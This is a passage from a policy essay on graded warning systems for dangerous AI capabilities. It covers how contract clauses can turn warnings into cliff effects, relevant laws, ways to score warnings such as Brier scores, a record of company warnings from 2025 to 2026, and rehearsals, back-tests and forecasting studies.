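The longer notice is less alarming, although it states the danger more openly. Customers learn that they can carry on as usual, and software maintainers learn where to get help. In December 2027, anyone can check whether the model has crossed the threshold. The notice doesn't reveal which attacks the model completed, so it is of little use to an attacker.

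A watch notice would give the probability that a particular model is already over the threshold and the date by which the issuer will decide. If the assessors can't agree on a probability, the issuer should publish the range of their estimates rather than say only that the model "may" be over the threshold.

### How outsiders can rebuild the cliff

Even if an issuer attaches only mild actions to a watch, others can attach severe ones. An insurer could cancel cover for any business that uses a model on watch, a government department could ban such models from its contracts, and a lender could demand repayment. A watch meant to start a 45-day review would then have much the same effect as a rating trigger.

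Clauses like these would also discourage testing. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of putting a model on watch, and the review that follows costs the developer $5 million. Running the test then costs the developer an average of $1.5 million. If customers paying $400 million a year can cancel when the model goes on watch, and half of them would, a watch costs $205 million and the average cost of running the test rises to $61.5 million. The developer then has about 40 times as much financial reason to avoid the test, even though the model is no more dangerous.

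Contracts can protect customers without this effect. A hospital could require its supplier to disclose a watch, explain the safeguards and help it move to another model by a fixed date. The contract could let the hospital cancel only if the developer misses a deadline for safeguards, which would reward the developer for preparing. Regulators spent years removing automatic references to credit ratings after the financial crisis, and it would be easier to keep AI warnings out of such clauses from the start than to remove them later.

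Current laws mostly require developers to explain and follow their own thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves capability thresholds to large developers, who must publish a framework describing how they define and assess them. If they don't follow it, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries give officials early information, but the law doesn't separately require developers to announce that a model is nearing a threshold.

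Making a framework enforceable gives a developer a reason to promise less in it, because a company that commits to monthly tests during an outlook could be penalized for missing one. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents separate from their better-known policies. OpenAI complies with California's SB 53 through its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic addresses the law in separate compliance documents because, it says, it wants to keep its main policy focused. Whatever their reasons, a court may not enforce promises made in the better-known policies.

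New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI law has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties depend mainly on a model's scale, and it presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose large-scale risk. Developers who sign the Code of Practice also use their own tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it must reassess a model and update its report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and a watch on a released model might well imply that they don't. None of these laws requires a shutdown just because a developer has put its own model on a warning level.

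No publicly known loan, insurance policy or procurement contract uses a threshold from a safety framework as a trigger. Undisclosed ones may exist, since companies had disclosed fewer than a quarter of the rating triggers that Moody's found in 2002. The nearest known case is a different kind of threshold, in terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025. A revenue-sharing arrangement between them would have ended if OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. Because so much money depended on that declaration, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it.

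## Testing whether the warnings work

To judge a warning system, outsiders need dated records of its warnings, the confirmed threshold crossings, and what developers did in response. They also need several measures, because an issuer can do well on one even if its warnings are useless. For example, an issuer that kept every developer under a permanent warning would never miss a crossing, but nobody would learn anything from the warnings.

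### What to measure

Suppose an issuer gives ten outlooks over several years. Six end in a crossing and four lapse, while two other models cross a threshold without any outlook. The issuer warned of six of the eight crossings (75%), and six of its ten warnings (60%) were followed by a crossing. If it had warned more readily, it would probably have caught more crossings but also raised more false alarms.

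A warning has to come early enough for safeguards to be ready before a model crosses the threshold. The share of crossings for which safeguards were ready in time is a better measure than the average lead time, because a warning that comes a year early doesn't make up for one that comes too late. The exact date of a crossing is often unknown, but it falls between the last test that ruled the capability out and the first that confirmed it.

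Outsiders can check whether the response grew in steps by adding up what the developer spent at each warning level. A developer that spends $20 million during the outlook, $30 million during the watch and $50 million once the model is over the threshold has spent half of the total at one level. If it spends $5 million, $5 million and $90 million instead, that share is 90%, and the warnings have done little to soften the cliff effect.

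### Scoring the probabilities

An issuer is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. It takes many forecasts to check this directly. A simpler measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

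*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the crossing came within the stated period and 0 if it didn't. Here is the calculation for four invented outlooks:

| Stated probability | Did a crossing follow? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

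The average Brier score is 0.135, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25. An issuer gets the best expected score by reporting its honest estimate. If it believes the chance is 60%, it can expect a score of 0.24 if it says so, but 0.33 if it exaggerates to 90%.

The Brier score is less useful for watches, which can begin at a probability of only 5%. If one watch in 20 ends in a crossing, an issuer that always says 5% scores 0.0475. An issuer that always says 0%, and so misses every crossing, scores 0.05, which is almost as good. Counting the crossings that the issuer missed is more informative for watches.

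### What seven warnings can prove

None of the companies that have warned about AI models since 2025 gave a numerical probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their warnings. The table shows how the warnings did on the other measures.

| Warning | Did a crossing follow? | Notice before the crossing | Time safeguards took | How the response grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons, February 2025 | Never established | Unknown; three months before activation | 20 months | In steps: faster preparation, then activation |
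| Google, cyberattacks, May 2025 | None reported by November 2025 | Nothing to measure | Not published | One light step: more tests and faster work on safeguards |
| OpenAI, biology, June 2025 | Never established | Unknown; 29 days before launch | Not published | In steps: a trial on o3, then full safeguards |
| Google, biological and similar weapons, August 2025 | No; ruled out by November | Nothing to measure | Not published | All at once: alert, release and extra safeguards |
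| Anthropic, automated research, February 2026 | Yes, partly on a forecast | Nine months, but the threshold changed | Not published | A risk report first; later steps unclear |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability announced without a threshold | None | Not published | Mostly at once: limited access and official meetings |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Yes | At most 25 days, probably none | Not published; 27 days from notice to release | Several controls at once, then limits on access |

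Both confirmed crossings had a prior notice. But if Mythos also counts as a crossing, and if Astra already had the ability when OpenAI gave notice, the issuers warned in time of only one of the three crossings.

There were six threshold warnings, excluding Mythos. Two ended with the threshold crossed, one ended with the model cleared, and three have no clear outcome.

If all three unclear cases were crossings, five of the six warnings (83%) were right, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 36% to nearly 100%. An issuer whose warnings are right 36% of the time would get at least five right in about one of every 40 sets of six. If none of the three was a crossing, only two of the six warnings were right, and the interval runs from about 4% to 78%. The record is therefore consistent with both a very good warning system and a very poor one.

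With 50 correct warnings out of 60, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 92%. At the recent pace of about four threshold warnings a year, collecting 60 would take 15 years. These intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but the same few companies issue the warnings and often reuse their tests.

### Why a heeded warning can look false

If a borrower repairs its finances while on watch, the rating agency's warning looks like a false alarm. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses a related problem with share prices. Directors may treat a falling share price as a sign that they should replace the chief executive, but traders who expect the replacement will pay more for the shares.

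Suppose a company is worth $80 million under a mediocre chief executive and $60 million under a bad one, and replacing the bad one would add $20 million. Traders know which kind the company has, but the board doesn't. If traders expect the board to replace a bad chief executive, they will value the company at $80 million in either case, so the board can't tell from the price whether to act. If the board therefore does nothing, the value under a bad chief executive will drop to $60 million. The board would then know to act, but once traders expected it to, the value would return to $80 million.

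Bond and colleagues found that the board can still learn from the price if it has fairly precise information of its own. With less precise information, it may intervene too often or too rarely. It can also watch the prices of several securities, publish what it knows, or set up a market where traders bet on whether it will intervene. The betting market separates what traders think of the company from what they think the board will do.

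Forecasts of harm from AI have the same ambiguity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert surveyed put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if models were also protected against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Someone who saw only the 0.4% could hardly tell whether the models were harmless or the safeguards were good.

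Harm is also too rare to provide a quick test of the warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. Experts quoted in the paper put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. A forecast of 3% would also mean that a catastrophe was unlikely, so 2030 would probably pass without showing which forecast was closer.

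Scoring warnings on whether a model crosses the capability threshold avoids much of this trouble, because good preparation doesn't remove the ability. The problem returns if the developer responds to a warning by delaying its next training run or leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. An outlook can therefore include separate probabilities of a crossing, such as 60% if training goes ahead as planned and 25% if the developer delays its largest run by six months. The scorer then uses only the forecast for the course the developer took.

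### Rehearsals

Because models rarely cross dangerous capability thresholds, developers and governments also need tests that don't depend on real crossings, such as rehearsing the response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, run with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government backed FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so the government could no longer solve the problem through FlowGPT's developer.

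Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on its developer. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. But the attacks had already begun when the exercise started, so it couldn't show how the officials would have used an earlier warning.

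AI companies hold exercises too. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that OpenAI confirmed its teams work through a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes concerns the political backlash after a disaster and focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' policies neglect how institutions would coordinate if prevention failed. It proposes commitments made in advance, shared protocols and permanent forums for coordination. A rehearsal that began with a threshold warning could test such arrangements, but no company or institute appears to have published an account of one.

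A developer could run a drill by giving staff an invented test result that puts a model on watch. Observers would time how long staff took to restrict access to the weights and reach the right official, and note whether anyone took measures meant for a confirmed crossing. Staff would later receive evidence that cleared the model, to see whether they lifted the restrictions. The organisers could also invite customers and randomly give half of them a vague notice and half a precise one. If more customers cancelled contracts after the vague notice, that would be better evidence about wording than the seven real warnings can provide.

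### Re-running old models

Developers can also back-test the warnings by retesting old models with today's methods to see when each warning should have come. In the illustrative test, the alert threshold is 40 and the watch threshold is 68. Suppose models from January, April and July scored 31, 43 and 55 when new, so the alert came in April. If they score 42, 56 and 70 with today's tools and computing budget, the alert should have come in January and the watch in July.

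The three lost months suggest how large an allowance the developer needs for abilities that its tests fail to draw out. But if it adjusts the alert threshold until it fits the old results, it won't know whether the new setting will work for the next model. The lost months don't prove that staff were careless, since today's tools may not have existed in January.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows how to guard against this, using small language models and a harmless ability, continuing a pattern that had appeared earlier in a text. The early sign was that part of the model had learned to look at the preceding token. In 30 models that differed only in their random starting points, this sign appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the models' overall error predicted equally well the order in which they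 would gain the ability, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted time range for all ten models with a wider design, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms on six models that Howe had set up so that the ability could not develop.

In a harder test, Howe made a language in which looking at the preceding token was useful for other reasons, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten models that couldn't develop the ability. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in the models' behaviour. A biology test could similarly mislead if models scored higher because they had learned more medicine, without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon.

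Howe also ran a back-test on saved copies of older public models. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the early sign but not the ability after a billion tokens of training. It had the ability by 21 billion tokens. Howe limits the findings to small models and abilities with a known early sign inside the model, and it is unclear whether dangerous abilities have one. No AI company appears to have published a back-test of its own alert threshold.

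### Forecasting results in advance

Issuers can test their judgement more quickly by forecasting results that are due soon. Two recent studies did this for biology, and their forecasters erred in opposite directions. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

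In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to AI would complete three core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% for novices who had only the internet. The superforecasters' median forecast was 16%, closer than the virologists' 40%, though the groups were small.

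People can underestimate how quickly AI will pass a written test and overestimate how much it will help in a laboratory. An issuer should score the two kinds of forecast separately, and should not assume that the leading experts on a danger are the best at predicting it.

### Signs of failure

Some problems should be visible long before there are enough crossings for reliable statistics. One is a watch that never ends, since the illustrative scheme gives an issuer at most 90 days, including the extension, to reach a decision or admit that it can't. A long run of cleared models is less worrying. If each watch has a 5% chance of ending in a crossing, 20 in a row will end without one about 36% of the time. A run of about 60 would be surprising.

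Another bad sign is a threshold that moves after a model has come close to it, as Google's did between its 2025 weapons alert and the all-clear. The issuer can publish the verdict under both the old and new definitions so that others can judge whether the new one is better. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, already requires companies to log how and why they change their frameworks, with a version number and date. The log would be more useful if it included both verdicts.

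Crossings without any prior warning are also a concern, although a sudden jump in ability can cause one even in a well-run system. Back-testing the previous model can help distinguish such a jump from a failure in the system. If the previous model was already over the alert threshold when tested with the methods of its time, the issuer missed or ignored the signal. If it was far below the threshold even with today's methods, an earlier alert would have required a different test.

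Finally, nearly all of the response may come at one level. If that level is "reached", the earlier warnings did little to help anyone prepare. If it is the outlook or the watch, people may be treating a possible crossing as a confirmed one, or outside contracts may require them to act. The issuer can't identify the cause from the spending figures, so it has to ask customers, insurers and the developer's own staff why they acted when they did.
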